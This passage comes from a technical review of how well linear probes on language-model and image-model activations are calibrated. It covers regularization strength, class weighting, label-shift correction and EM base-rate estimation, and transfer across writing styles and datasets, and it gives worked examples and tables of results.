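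The theory predicts the size of the error because the length and angle barely vary between training sets when n and d are both large. Bai and colleagues take this result from Sur and Candès (2019), whose equations determine both values from d/n and the length of w*. In simulations with 100 dimensions and between 400 and 10,000 items, the probes were overconfident at every sample size, and the measured curves nearly matched the predicted ones. Logistic regression on 25,000 small photographs with 3,072 features each was also overconfident, although real photographs do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

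Clarté and colleagues extend the analysis to penalized logistic regression. As the penalty grows, overconfidence shrinks and eventually turns into underconfidence, so calibration is best at some intermediate strength. Accuracy is a poor guide to that strength. With ten items per dimension and no penalty, the classifier was still clearly overconfident, even though its error rate was 17.4%, compared with 17.3% for the best possible method on the same data.

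### A guarantee for penalized training and its conditions

Fujisawa and Futami prove that L2-regularized training can by itself produce a small smooth calibration error, which measures how much a gradual adjustment of the scores could still improve them. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

smooth calibration error ≤ √(λ + e) + 6R + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, and e is the gap between the objective value that training reached and the best possible value. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the permitted functions can fit random labels. With λ = 0.01 and perfect optimization, the first term is 0.1.

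That term limits the error only on the training data, and taken alone it seems to favour the weakest possible penalty. The other two terms account for the added error on new data. A weaker penalty allows larger functions, which fit random labels better and so raise R.

The bound also requires that if the set of permitted functions contains a function f, it must contain f plus any gradual function of f's output. The set of linear functions does not meet this condition, because adding a curved function of f's output to a linear f makes the result nonlinear. The theorem therefore does not cover a linear probe on activations.

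Fujisawa and Futami prove that the condition holds for a Laplace kernel with a single input. A predictor with this kernel is a weighted sum of peaks, each centered on a training item. The single-input case suits recalibrating one score, but even then the complexity term is at least 12/√n, or 0.38 for n = 1,000 items. The condition fails for Laplace kernels with several inputs and for Gaussian kernels. For these, the paper gives a bound that shrinks more slowly with n.

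### Where each type of probe gets its scale

Logistic regression is the only common linear probe whose training directly fits probabilities. Other probes either need a further step to produce probabilities or have scores whose scale is set by something other than the labels.

| Probe | What its raw output is | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A logit | Training labels and the penalty |
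| Difference of means | A weighted sum | The distance between the class averages |
| Linear support vector machine | A signed score, usually ±1 at the margin | The margin, then Platt scaling on held-out labels |
| Multilayer perceptron | Usually a logit | Training labels, the penalty and when training stops |
| Pooled probe | The logit of an average activation | Training labels, the penalty and dilution by other tokens |
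| Attention probe | The logit of a weighted average | Training labels, the penalty and how concentrated the weights are |

In logistic regression, the same value of C can penalize weights weakly in one study and strongly in another, depending on the scale of the activations and the size of the training set. If every activation has length 1, then ignoring the intercept, a weight vector of length 1 can only produce scores between 0.27 and 0.73. More extreme scores require longer weight vectors, which incur a larger penalty. In scikit-learn, C multiplies the sum of the losses over all items, so for a fixed C, the penalty becomes relatively weaker as the training set grows.

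In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) fitted logistic probes to eight image models on pathology datasets, which consist of small pictures of tissue. All activations were scaled to length 1, and C was kept at 1. The probes were underconfident in 252 of the 288 combinations of model, dataset and share of labels used. In one case, a probe trained on 682 pictures with 1,536 features each had an ECE of 0.465, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.020. The penalty had made this probe's scores far too cautious. With more features than pictures, the classes were almost certainly separable, so training without a penalty would have made the scores far too extreme.

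The difference-of-means probe that Marks and Tegmark used has no natural probability scale. Suppose the class averages are 6 units apart and we set the logit to zero halfway between them. A typical true statement is 3 units from that midpoint, so its logit is 6 × 3 = 18 and its score is 0.99999998. If we measured the activations in units ten times as large, the same statement would have a logit of 0.18 and a score of 0.54. Setting the scale correctly requires the spread within each class, which this probe doesn't use. If both classes are normal with a standard deviation of 3 along this direction and equally common, the correct logit is 18 / 3² = 2, which gives a score of 0.88.

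A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, so its output indicates a distance from that boundary. To turn this distance into a probability, researchers usually apply Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to labelled items. These items should not be the ones used to train the SVM. If the SVM separates its training items perfectly, a slope fitted to them grows without limit, as the weights of a logistic probe do.

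*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this approach with a max-margin probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. The probe is fitted only on the training split, and a separate logistic regression on the calibration split converts its three raw scores into three probabilities. The regression has 12 parameters, so a few hundred statements can determine its scale much more reliably than they could determine thousands of weights.

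Multilayer perceptrons add one or more nonlinear layers, which gives them more ways to fit the training labels perfectly. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared correctness probes on five language models, using 600 training and 400 test examples per subject area. Logistic regression was the best calibrated, and perceptrons with one or two layers had substantially higher calibration error in every area. Koyun found the opposite for the pathology models, where a perceptron with one hidden layer lowered ECE by an average of 0.128 with 1% of the labels and 0.039 with all of them.

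The two results are compatible if one set of linear probes was underconfident and the other was not. Koyun's were mostly underconfident, so a more flexible probe that produced sharper scores could be better calibrated. Sharper scores would worsen calibration if the linear probe was already well calibrated or overconfident. We therefore learn little about the probe types themselves by comparing them at one fixed penalty.

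Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, train a perceptron to predict a correction to the probability that a language model gives each option of a multiple-choice question, rather than a probability itself. The correction lies between −1 and 1. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.3, the ideal correction is 0.7. The scale of the final score therefore depends on both the model's probabilities and the probe.

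Pooled and attention probes combine the activations of several tokens. Suppose a linear probe with no intercept gives one of ten tokens a logit of 4 and the other nine a logit of 0. Applied to the average of the ten activations, it gives a logit of 0.4 and a score of 0.60. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. If it puts 90% of the weight on the informative token, the logit is 3.6 and the score is 0.97. Training can compensate for the dilution from averaging by increasing the norm of w, but the adjustment is fitted to the mix of informative and uninformative tokens in the training texts.

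### Regularization sweeps

A regularization sweep refits the same probe at several penalty strengths. No published study appears to have measured how calibration error changes with the regularization parameter C for truth probes on language models. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) comes closest. It varies an L1 penalty, which is based on the absolute size of the weights, for correctness probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Performance levelled off at a setting of 0.1 on every dataset. The plots show only predictive performance, so we can't tell from them whether calibration also levelled off there.

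Such a sweep would need to explain large errors. Mishra and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.341 for their truth probes on medical answers, across 16 combinations of language model and writing style. Refitting a slope and an intercept reduced it to 0.135, so much of the error was in the scale or offset of the logits. ECE alone cannot distinguish scale errors from offset errors, or show whether the scores were too extreme or too cautious.

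Koyun's study has the most detailed sweep of penalty strength, but it concerns image models. Koyun refitted the pathology probes at five values of C from 0.01 to 100. On test data from the same source as the training data, the ranking of the eight models by AUROC changed little with C. The average rank correlation with the ranking at C = 1 was 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For ECE the correlation was 0.02, so the calibration ranking at C = 1 gave almost no information about the ranking at other values.

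The sweep also changed how AUROC and calibration were related across the pathology models. The table gives the rank correlation between them. A positive value means that models with higher AUROC also had better-calibrated probes.

| C | Correlation with 1% of labels | Correlation with all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.41 | −0.46 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.54 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
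| 100 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

With all labels, changing only the penalty, from C = 0.01 to C = 100, would reverse a study's conclusion that good discrimination goes with poor calibration.

Koyun then took probes trained to tell two kinds of colon polyp apart, again on image models, and tested them on detecting tumours in lymph nodes. With all source labels, the ECE of four of the models (UNI, Virchow2, GigaPath and H-Optimus-0) was between 0.221 and 0.246 with a strong penalty (C = 0.01) and between 0.443 and 0.498 with a weak one (C = 100). Koyun takes this as evidence that a weak penalty lets the probe become too specialized to its source data.

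The probes at C = 0.01 had lower error but still failed on the new task, where every model's probe assigned all the test pictures to a single class. At C = 1, transfer AUROC for this and similar pairs of tasks was near 0.5, so the ranking was close to chance there too. A strong penalty can thus make a failed probe less confident in its mistakes, but it can't make the probe's direction relevant to the new labels.

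### Choosing C and the layer

Researchers usually try several penalties and layers and keep the combination that does best on held-out labelled data. If they judge by AUROC or by accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5, they cannot detect a wrong scale. Changing C affects AUROC because it alters the direction of the weight vector as well as its length, but the value of C that gives the best direction may not give the best length.

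Log loss and the Brier score depend on the scale of the scores. Clarté and colleagues compared the regularization penalty that minimizes classification error with the one that minimizes log loss. Both gave nearly the same test error, but the penalty chosen by log loss made the classifier significantly less overconfident in most settings. This advantage reversed when samples were large and labels were noisy. Even where average calibration improved, the best achievable probabilities varied more among items with the same score, so scores for individual items were not necessarily closer to the truth.

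Miao and colleagues' selection rule also depends on scale. They choose their perceptron's settings by how much of the variance in the ideal corrections it explains on validation data. A predicted correction has the same squared error as the corrected probability, so this amounts to choosing by Brier score, before the later steps that make the options' probabilities add up to 1.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trains correctness probes on about 10,000 answers to trivia questions. It tests every layer, two places within each layer to read the activation, and eleven values of C from 0.0025 to 5, but excludes the probes at C = 5 because they failed to converge properly. It ranks the remaining configurations separately by ECE, by AUROC and by how often the top-scoring answer among several to the same question is right, then selects the one with the best average rank. For Qwen3-14B this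 was layer 24 with C = 0.005, and for Ministral-3-8B it was layer 20 with C = 1, a value 200 times as large.

Only one of these three rankings depends on the probability scale, and ranks ignore the size of differences. Between two probes, one with an ECE of 0.05 would beat one with an ECE of 0.015 if its AUROC and answer selection were even slightly better. The rule still gave good results here, with an ECE of 0.015 on new trivia questions for Qwen3-14B.

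Many configurations were also nearly tied on validation data from the same source. For each model, 40 configurations had validation Brier scores within 0.005 of the best, and the study tested these on three other sets of factual questions. For Qwen3-14B, the worst of the 40 on each set had at least about twice the ECE of the selected probe.

| Question set | ECE of selected probe | Worst ECE among the 40 near-ties |
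|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 0.014 | 0.079 |
| NQ-open | 0.078 | 0.164 |
| SimpleQA | 0.075 | 0.132 |

For Ministral-3-8B, the worst near-tie reached 0.217 on SimpleQA. Probes that differ negligibly on trivia questions can therefore differ greatly in calibration on other data, and a study that reports only its selected probe understates this uncertainty.

Another approach is to choose the direction and scale of the weights separately. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides the log loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. For penalized logistic regression, it derives how each part changes with the penalty. It recommends minimizing refinement error first and calibrating afterwards. For a probe, this means using the penalty to find a good direction, then setting the length of the weights on separate labelled data.

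## Class balance in training and base rates in use

A logistic probe's intercept controls where its scores are centred. Fitting the probe normally sets the intercept so that the average training score equals the share of positive labels in the training data. The intercept stays the same when the probe is used on new data, so if fewer items there are true or correct, the scores are too high, even if the probe ranks the items as well as before.

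### Balanced training sets and unbalanced tasks

Truth datasets are usually half true and half false, and some researchers balance correctness data too. *LUMOS* (2026) fits a probe to the activation at the last token and pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, so the probe can't learn that hard questions tend to get wrong answers.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained correctness probes on models that reason at length and produce several intermediate answers. The base rate, the share of intermediate answers that were right, ranged from 21% for the smallest model on logic puzzles to 84% for larger models on school mathematics. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B alone, it was 77% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 35% on the harder AIME problems.

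Base rates also depend on a statement's form, since "A and B" is true less often than A alone, and on the question format, since a guess is more likely to be correct when there are fewer options.

### The correction under label shift

If label shift holds, we can correct for a new base rate without refitting the probe. Let π be the base rate of a dataset. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with activation h is positive are

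P(y = 1 | h) / P(y = 0 | h) = [p(h | y = 1) / p(h | y = 0)] · [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor on the right compares how common the activation is among positive and negative items. Label shift leaves it unchanged, so only the second factor differs between the training data, with base rate π_s, and the target data, with base rate π_t. Taking logarithms and subtracting one equation from the other gives

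target logit = training logit + ln(π_t / (1 − π_t)) − ln(π_s / (1 − π_s)).

Suppose a probe trained on balanced data gives a statement a score of 0.70, and only 20% of the target statements are true. The score corresponds to a logit of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The log-odds of the base rate are 0 in training and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 on the target data, so the corrected logit is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54, which gives a score of 0.37. The next table gives corrected scores for other original scores and base rates.

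| Score from balanced training | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes the effective cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 on the corrected scores is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.80 on the original scores if 20% of the target statements are true, and 0.95 if 5% are.

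Medical researchers also often train on more balanced data than a clinic will see, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. In a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), this kind of mismatch moves the curve on a reliability diagram off the diagonal, and correcting for it brings the curve nearly back.

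The formula assumes that the scores were calibrated on the training distribution. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that shifting the scores is not enough if they were miscalibrated before the base rate changed. For example, on balanced data, a probe whose logits are three times too large gives a score of 0.93 to items that are true 70% of the time. If the base rate falls to 20%, the formula subtracts 1.39 from the logit, which gives 0.76, but the correct probability is 0.37. The logits have to be rescaled first, on data with the original base rate.

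We also need to know the new base rate. If we label 100 target items and find 20 positives, a 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 12% to 28%, and the corrected value of a 0.70 score could be from 0.24 to 0.48. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) instead uses such a sample to choose the shift that makes the average corrected score equal the sample's share of positives. Under label shift, the two methods agree apart from sampling error if the scores were calibrated. If every activation has also moved along the probe's direction, matching the average corrects for that movement too, but the formula does not.

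### Class weights and resampling

Many researchers train on unbalanced data but give the rarer class more weight in the loss. Suppose positive items get a weight of a and negative items a weight of 1. Among items with similar activations, of which a share q are positive, the average penalty for a score p is

−a·q·ln p − (1 − q)·ln(1 − p).

If positive items get a times the weight of negative items in the log loss, the expected loss on an item with probability q of being positive is smallest when the probe's score p satisfies p/(1 − p) = a·q/(1 − q). Weighting therefore adds ln a to the ideal logit of every item. The "balanced" setting in scikit-learn gives both classes the same total weight, so a is the ratio of negatives to positives. If 24% of programs pass their tests, as with Qwen3-Coder's C++ programs, a is 3.17 and each ideal logit rises by 1.15. A program with a 24% chance of passing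 then gets a score of 0.50.

Resampling affects the intercept in the same way as class weighting, since repeating each positive item three times has the same effect on the loss as tripling its weight. Discarding negatives until the classes are equal also produces balanced scores, but with 240 positives and 760 negatives it removes 520 of the 1,000 examples. The smaller training set can make the probe more overconfident, which changing the intercept cannot fix.

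The added constant does not affect AUROC, but in practice class weighting can change the ranking slightly. It gives errors on one class more weight in the loss, so if a linear probe can't fit the true probabilities exactly, the best direction for w shifts a little.

The ln a rule is less reliable for probes with more weights than training items. If such a probe separates the classes perfectly, class weights have little influence on the solution unless a penalty keeps the probe's weights small. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, cite a similar finding that weighting training examples works less well than expected for deep networks. It is therefore safer to compare the average score with the share of positives on held-out data with its original class balance.

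Zhang and colleagues weighted positive items in the loss by the ratio of negatives to positives, multiplied by a factor α that they tuned. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 84% of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's intermediate answers were right. With α = 1, the logits that minimize this loss would all have been too low by 1.69, so a score of 0.50 would have meant an 84% chance of being right. The measured ECE was only 0.03, so the chosen α probably undid most of the weighting. Knowing only that a study used a class-weighted loss is therefore not enough to tell which base rate its scores reflect.

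### Estimating the base rate without labels

The target data often has no labels, so its base rate can't be measured directly. The probe's average score on that data is a poor estimate because it still reflects the training base rate. The share of items scoring above a cutoff is also a poor estimate.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, correct that share using the classifier's known error rates. Suppose that on held-out training data, a probe accepts 80% of true statements and 30% of false ones at a cutoff of 0.5. On the target data it accepts 40% of all statements. The base rate π must then satisfy

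0.8π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.4,

so π is 0.20. This method, black-box shift estimation, doesn't need calibrated scores. It needs a probe that accepts the two classes at different rates, because the calculation divides by the difference between those rates, here 0.5. If a weak probe accepted 55% of true statements and 45% of false ones, an error of 2 percentage points in the observed share would become an error of 20 points in the base rate. The result can also be negative, in which case users of the method set it to zero.

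Expectation-maximization (EM), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied to this problem in 2002, uses the full range of scores. It starts from the training base rate, corrects every target score with the formula above, and uses the average corrected score as the new estimate of the base rate. It repeats these steps with each new estimate until the estimate stops changing.

The earlier example had fifty statements with scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, calibrated on balanced data. Under label shift to a base rate of 20%, the average uncorrected score is 0.40. EM's estimate of the base rate starts at 0.50, falls to 0.40, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.27 in the first four rounds, and eventually reaches the correct 0.20.

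Miscalibrated scores make EM's estimate of the share of true statements wrong. If the probe's logits are three times too large, the estimate settles at 0.30 instead of 0.20. If they are all too high by 3, it rises to 1.00, which would mean that every statement is true. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood EM maximizes has no local maxima below the global maximum, so more rounds or a different starting point would not help.

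*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proved that EM converges to the true base rate as the target sample grows if the scores are calibrated on the training distribution and are distributed differently in each class. In a simple two-class example, EM's error is proportional to both the size of the label shift and the calibration error. With good calibration, EM's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of black-box shift estimation, which loses information by reducing each score to accept or reject. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must be reasonably accurate, a condition that later work rarely mentions.

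Alexandari and colleagues therefore recalibrate on held-out training data before running EM. In their tests, temperature scaling alone left systematic bias, and methods that also fit an intercept worked better. With two classes, their preferred method is the same as Platt scaling. They also recommend using the average calibrated score on held-out data as the training base rate, instead of the share of positive labels. EM then does not change its base rate estimate when the data distribution has not changed, even if the scores are slightly biased.

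Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested EM on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options. They created label shift by resampling test items within each class, so the label shift assumption held by construction. EM lowered ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was initially worst calibrated. The effect was not statistically significant on the other three datasets. Recalibration with labels reduced ECE much further.

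Both estimators fail if the distribution of probe scores within either class changes in the target data. In the black-box example, suppose the target statements come from an unfamiliar subject and the probe accepts 50% of the false ones instead of 30%. If 20% of the statements are true, the probe accepts 56% of all statements, and the method estimates the base rate at 52%.

### A video probe with reversed base rates

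*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, October 2026) reports an extreme case of this failure. Its linear probes, trained on models that answer questions about videos, predict whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer. This differs from predicting correctness, because a model may see the evidence and still answer wrongly, or guess correctly before the evidence appears. The results are relevant here because the probes are ordinary logistic regressions on activations, with balanced class weights.

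Ben-Ami and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.10 and 0.14 in three within-dataset evaluations. They then took a probe fitted on 3,059 video windows, 69% of which contained the evidence, and applied it unchanged to 3,913 windows from another benchmark, OVO-Bench, where only 13% contained it.

| Measure on OVO-Bench | Value |
|---|---|
| AUROC, carried-over probe | 0.75 |
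| AUROC, probe fitted on OVO-Bench | 0.83 |
| ECE, carried-over probe | 0.81 |
| Mean score, carried-over probe | 0.94 |
| Accuracy at the carried-over cutoff | 0.14 |
| Accuracy at a cutoff chosen on OVO-Bench | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of always predicting "not ready" | 0.87 |

The probe kept most of its ranking ability but classified 99% of the windows as ready. The change in base rate alone cannot explain this. Balanced weights make a probe's average score about 0.5 on an even mixture of the two classes. Under pure label shift, the average should be lower when less than half of the windows are ready, but it was 0.94. The activations of at least one class must therefore have moved along the probe's direction. The base-rate formula would subtract 1.90 from each logit, which would lower a score of 0.94 only to about 0.70.

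Refitting only the intercept on eight labelled videos corrected the cutoff and raised accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86. Choosing the cutoff that maximized the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on the same videos gave an accuracy of only 0.70, because that criterion, unlike accuracy, weights the two classes equally. Across seven test settings with base rates between 13% and 29%, refitting on eight videos closed 93% of the average gap to the best possible cutoff. In five balanced settings, the original cutoff was already nearly optimal, and refitting it slightly lowered accuracy.

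These gains are smaller than they look, because even the best cutoff beat a constant prediction of "not ready" by at most 0.028 in the seven unbalanced settings, and it did marginally worse on OVO-Bench. The repair mainly stops the probe from labeling almost everything ready. The probe's useful information is in how it ranks windows, and a system can use that ranking to pick the most promising one without a cutoff.

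Ben-Ami and colleagues argue that methods without labels could not have made this repair. Black-box shift estimation starts from the share of windows above the cutoff, which was 99%, so it would estimate that nearly all windows were ready. Temperature scaling would leave accuracy unchanged at 0.14 for a cutoff of 0.5.

### A comparison from emotion classification

Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, measured how much of a transfer error comes from base rates. They fine-tuned whole language models instead of fitting probes, but the problem has the same form. They used three collections of texts labeled for anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, with very different base rates. A classifier trained on one collection flagged 71% of 2,765 texts as fearful, while a classifier trained on another flagged 8% of the same texts, although the two ranked the texts similarly (correlation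 0.90).

Applying the classifiers from each collection to the other two gave 30 combinations of emotion, source and target. The table shows the average excess Brier score, which is how much higher (worse) a transferred classifier's score was than that of a classifier trained on the target collection and given the corresponding correction.

| Correction | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.112 |
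| Log-odds shift from the known base rates | 0.055 |
| EM without target labels | 0.122 |
| EM after calibration on source data | 0.125 |
| Intercept fitted to target labels | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling with target labels | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression with target labels | 0.023 |

Correcting with the known base rates removed about half of the error and improved 28 of the 30 combinations. EM, which estimates the base rates, increased the average error, and calibrating on the source collection first did not fix this. This is probably because the classes themselves differed between collections. Transferred classifiers lost 55% of the discrimination component of the Brier score, which would not have happened if only the base rates had changed. Wrongly assuming label shift therefore did less harm when the base rates were known than when EM relied on that assumption to estimate them.

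The fitted intercept did better than the base-rate formula because it could correct an overall offset from any cause. It cut the excess error from 0.172 to 0.008 for one pair of collections, but only from 0.191 to 0.081 for another.

### Does label shift hold for correctness probes?

Suppose we collect a model's answers on one task, discard right or wrong answers at random until the classes are equal, train a probe on the rest, and use it on new answers to the same task. Random discarding doesn't change how activations are distributed within each class, so if nothing else changes, the log-odds correction for the base rate is exact for a calibrated probe. Balancing the classes with constructed examples can change those distributions. If the model never gave a wrong answer to a question, *LUMOS* picks one from the remaining answer choices. The probe then trains on wrong answers that the model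 might never give, and their activations may differ from those of its real mistakes.

The label shift assumption fits less well when the task becomes harder. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with labels that cause the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. When a correctness probe reads an activation before the model answers, the causation runs the other way, because the activation helps produce the answer that is later marked right or wrong. Harder questions can change the activations and, through them, the accuracy.

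In a hypothetical failure case, a model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, and its probe detects only whether a question is easy.

| Question | Probe score | Share of training set | Share of harder set | Score after base-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 50% | 10% | 0.77 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 50% | 90% | 0.14 |

Accuracy falls from 60% to 36%, but the original scores stay perfectly calibrated because this is covariate shift. The base-rate correction makes them miscalibrated, lowering the average score to 0.20. Black-box shift estimation would do even worse, with an estimated accuracy of −4%, which is clipped to zero. The AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.62 only because the harder set varies less in difficulty; the probe and its calibration are unchanged. A lower AUROC is therefore evidence against pure label shift, but it does not show that the scores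 are miscalibrated.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well correctness probes transfer between datasets. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.05 on new GSM8K problems, but an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.25 on AIME. Pure label shift would not have lowered the AUROC, so it can't explain the result unless the drop is sampling noise. The probe also hadn't learned the exact probability of correctness for every activation, because its ECE would then have stayed low. A probe trained on the logic puzzles ranked AIME answers about as well as one trained on AIME itself, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe.

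Base rates explain little of that last gap. The model was right on 44% of the logic puzzle answers and 35% of the AIME answers, so correcting for the difference would shift the logits by 0.38 and change each score by at most 0.10. If class weighting had made the probe behave as though its training data were balanced, the largest change in score would be 0.15. These estimates assume that the AIME test problems had about the same share of right answers as the AIME data overall. The AIME test set had only 30 problems and 323 intermediate answers, so all the AIME figures are noisy.

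With some target labels, we can test for label shift directly by comparing the scores of correct answers in the training and target data, and then those of wrong answers. Under label shift, both distributions stay the same. Without labels, a weaker check is whether the average target score lies between the training averages for wrong and correct answers. A value well outside that range, like the 0.94 in the video study, rules out pure label shift, but a value inside it doesn't confirm label shift. Öhman and Koufakou point out that a good fit from a single added constant doesn't confirm it either, because other changes can also move all the logits by the same amount.

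## New subjects, writing styles and datasets

A new subject or writing style can shift all of a probe's logits even if the base rate stays the same. Suppose every activation in a new dataset differs from a matching training activation by the same vector d. The logit becomes

w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d,

so every logit moves by w·d. If w·d is 3, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.95 and the AUROC stays the same, as in the earlier example of fifty statements.

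Only the part of the shift d that lies along the probe's weights w affects the scores. In an invented example, w has length 1 and a new style moves every activation by 20 units. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, with a typical cosine of 1/64, so the logits would move by only about 0.3. But a cosine of 0.15, which is still an angle of 81 degrees, would move them by 3, when the average true and false activations are only 4 units apart along w. The move is proportional to the length of w, so doubling w would increase it from 3 to 6, and an item that scored 0.50 before the change in style would then score 0.998.

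### Offset, spread and lost ranking

New inputs can also change the spread of logits within each class and the distance between the class averages. Suppose that half the statements are true and that the logits in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, averaging 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. These logits are calibrated. If new inputs change the averages to c + m for true statements and c − m for false ones, and the standard deviation to s, the calibrated logit for a statement with logit z is 2m(z − c)/s².

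| Change | Average logit, true and false | Standard deviation | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Share true at a score of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and −2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| All logits rise by 3 | 5 and 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| All logits double | 4 and −4 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Classes move closer | 1 and −1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Doubling the logits and moving the classes closer together both make the scores overconfident, and halving the logits restores calibration in either case. Moving the classes closer also lowers AUROC, which halving the logits cannot restore. Accuracy at a fixed cutoff also doesn't distinguish a shift in the logits from a worse ranking, because it falls in both cases.

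An offset can lower AUROC if only some items have it. If half the items in the example have an offset of 3 and the other half have none, AUROC is 0.92 within each half but 0.87 overall. A false statement from the shifted half outranks a true one from the other half 36% of the time.

Subtracting the new dataset's average activation removes a uniform offset without using labels, provided the base rate has not changed. If only 20% of the new statements are true, their average logit in the example is −1.2 even without an offset. Centering raises this average to 0, although the logits should be lowered because true statements are rarer. A score of 0.50 then corresponds to a 7% chance of being true.

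### Medical questions in four styles

Most transfer experiments change subject, style and dataset at once. Mishra and colleagues separated the three in the medical study mentioned earlier. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote textbook, patient, clinical and casual versions of each, which gave 4,000 texts, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. The casual version of a question about the etiology of right-sided heart failure begins "ok so what actually causes".

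The probes read activations from four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to judge whether the answer was medically correct. Mishra and colleagues trained the probes on 800 textbook-style statements about 400 of the questions and tested them on statements in all four styles about the other 100. They also trained probes on each of the other three styles and on a mixture of all four. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models.

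| Test style | Trained on textbook style | Trained on the test style | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Patient | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Clinical note | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Casual post | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The textbook probes lost about 0.10 on average in the three unfamiliar styles. Training a probe on the patient style recovered the whole loss there, so the activations still separated right from wrong answers and the loss came from the textbook probes' weights. In clinical notes, retraining recovered only about a third of the loss, which suggests that the models' activations distinguish right from wrong answers less clearly in terse shorthand.

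These figures are somewhat optimistic because Mishra and colleagues used the test results to pick the best layer for each model and style. When they picked the layer using only textbook data, as someone without labels in the new style would have to, the average loss rose from about 0.10 to 0.16. Poulis and colleagues also found that layers with nearly perfect AUROC on the training task can differ widely in how well they transfer.

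The loss does not seem to depend much on which language model rewrote the questions. When a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote them, the average loss was 0.08. On 84 questions that real patients had posted online, the probes for the two larger models reached AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.68, similar to their results on Sonnet's patient and casual styles. The probes for the two smaller models reached only 0.61 and 0.54.

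Changing the medical specialty reduced performance less. The specialty was known for 351 of the questions, and probes trained on seven specialties lost only 0.03 AUROC on the other eight. Average AUROC varied more between specialties, from 0.71 for rheumatology to 0.86 for nephrology.

### From one exam to another

The largest losses came from new datasets. The textbook probes lost 0.12 on MMLU-medical, the medical part of a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. Their average AUROC on MedMCQA was 0.56, only slightly better than chance. Probes trained on MedMCQA had an AUROC of only 0.61 on MedQA.

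Mishra and colleagues looked for the cause by rewriting 100 of the short MedMCQA questions as long case descriptions like those in MedQA. AUROC stayed at 0.56 when the answers were unchanged, but reached 0.73 when Sonnet rewrote the answers as well. They conclude that the problem probably lies in how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers.

The rewriting may explain part of the drop, however. Sonnet tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that uses only word count reaches an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on Sonnet's texts but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. Probes trained and tested on the original MedQA answers had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.78 on the rewritten ones. The drop of 0.21 therefore reflects both a different exam and a switch from rewritten to original answers, and changing only the exam might cause a smaller drop.

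### Calibration across the four styles

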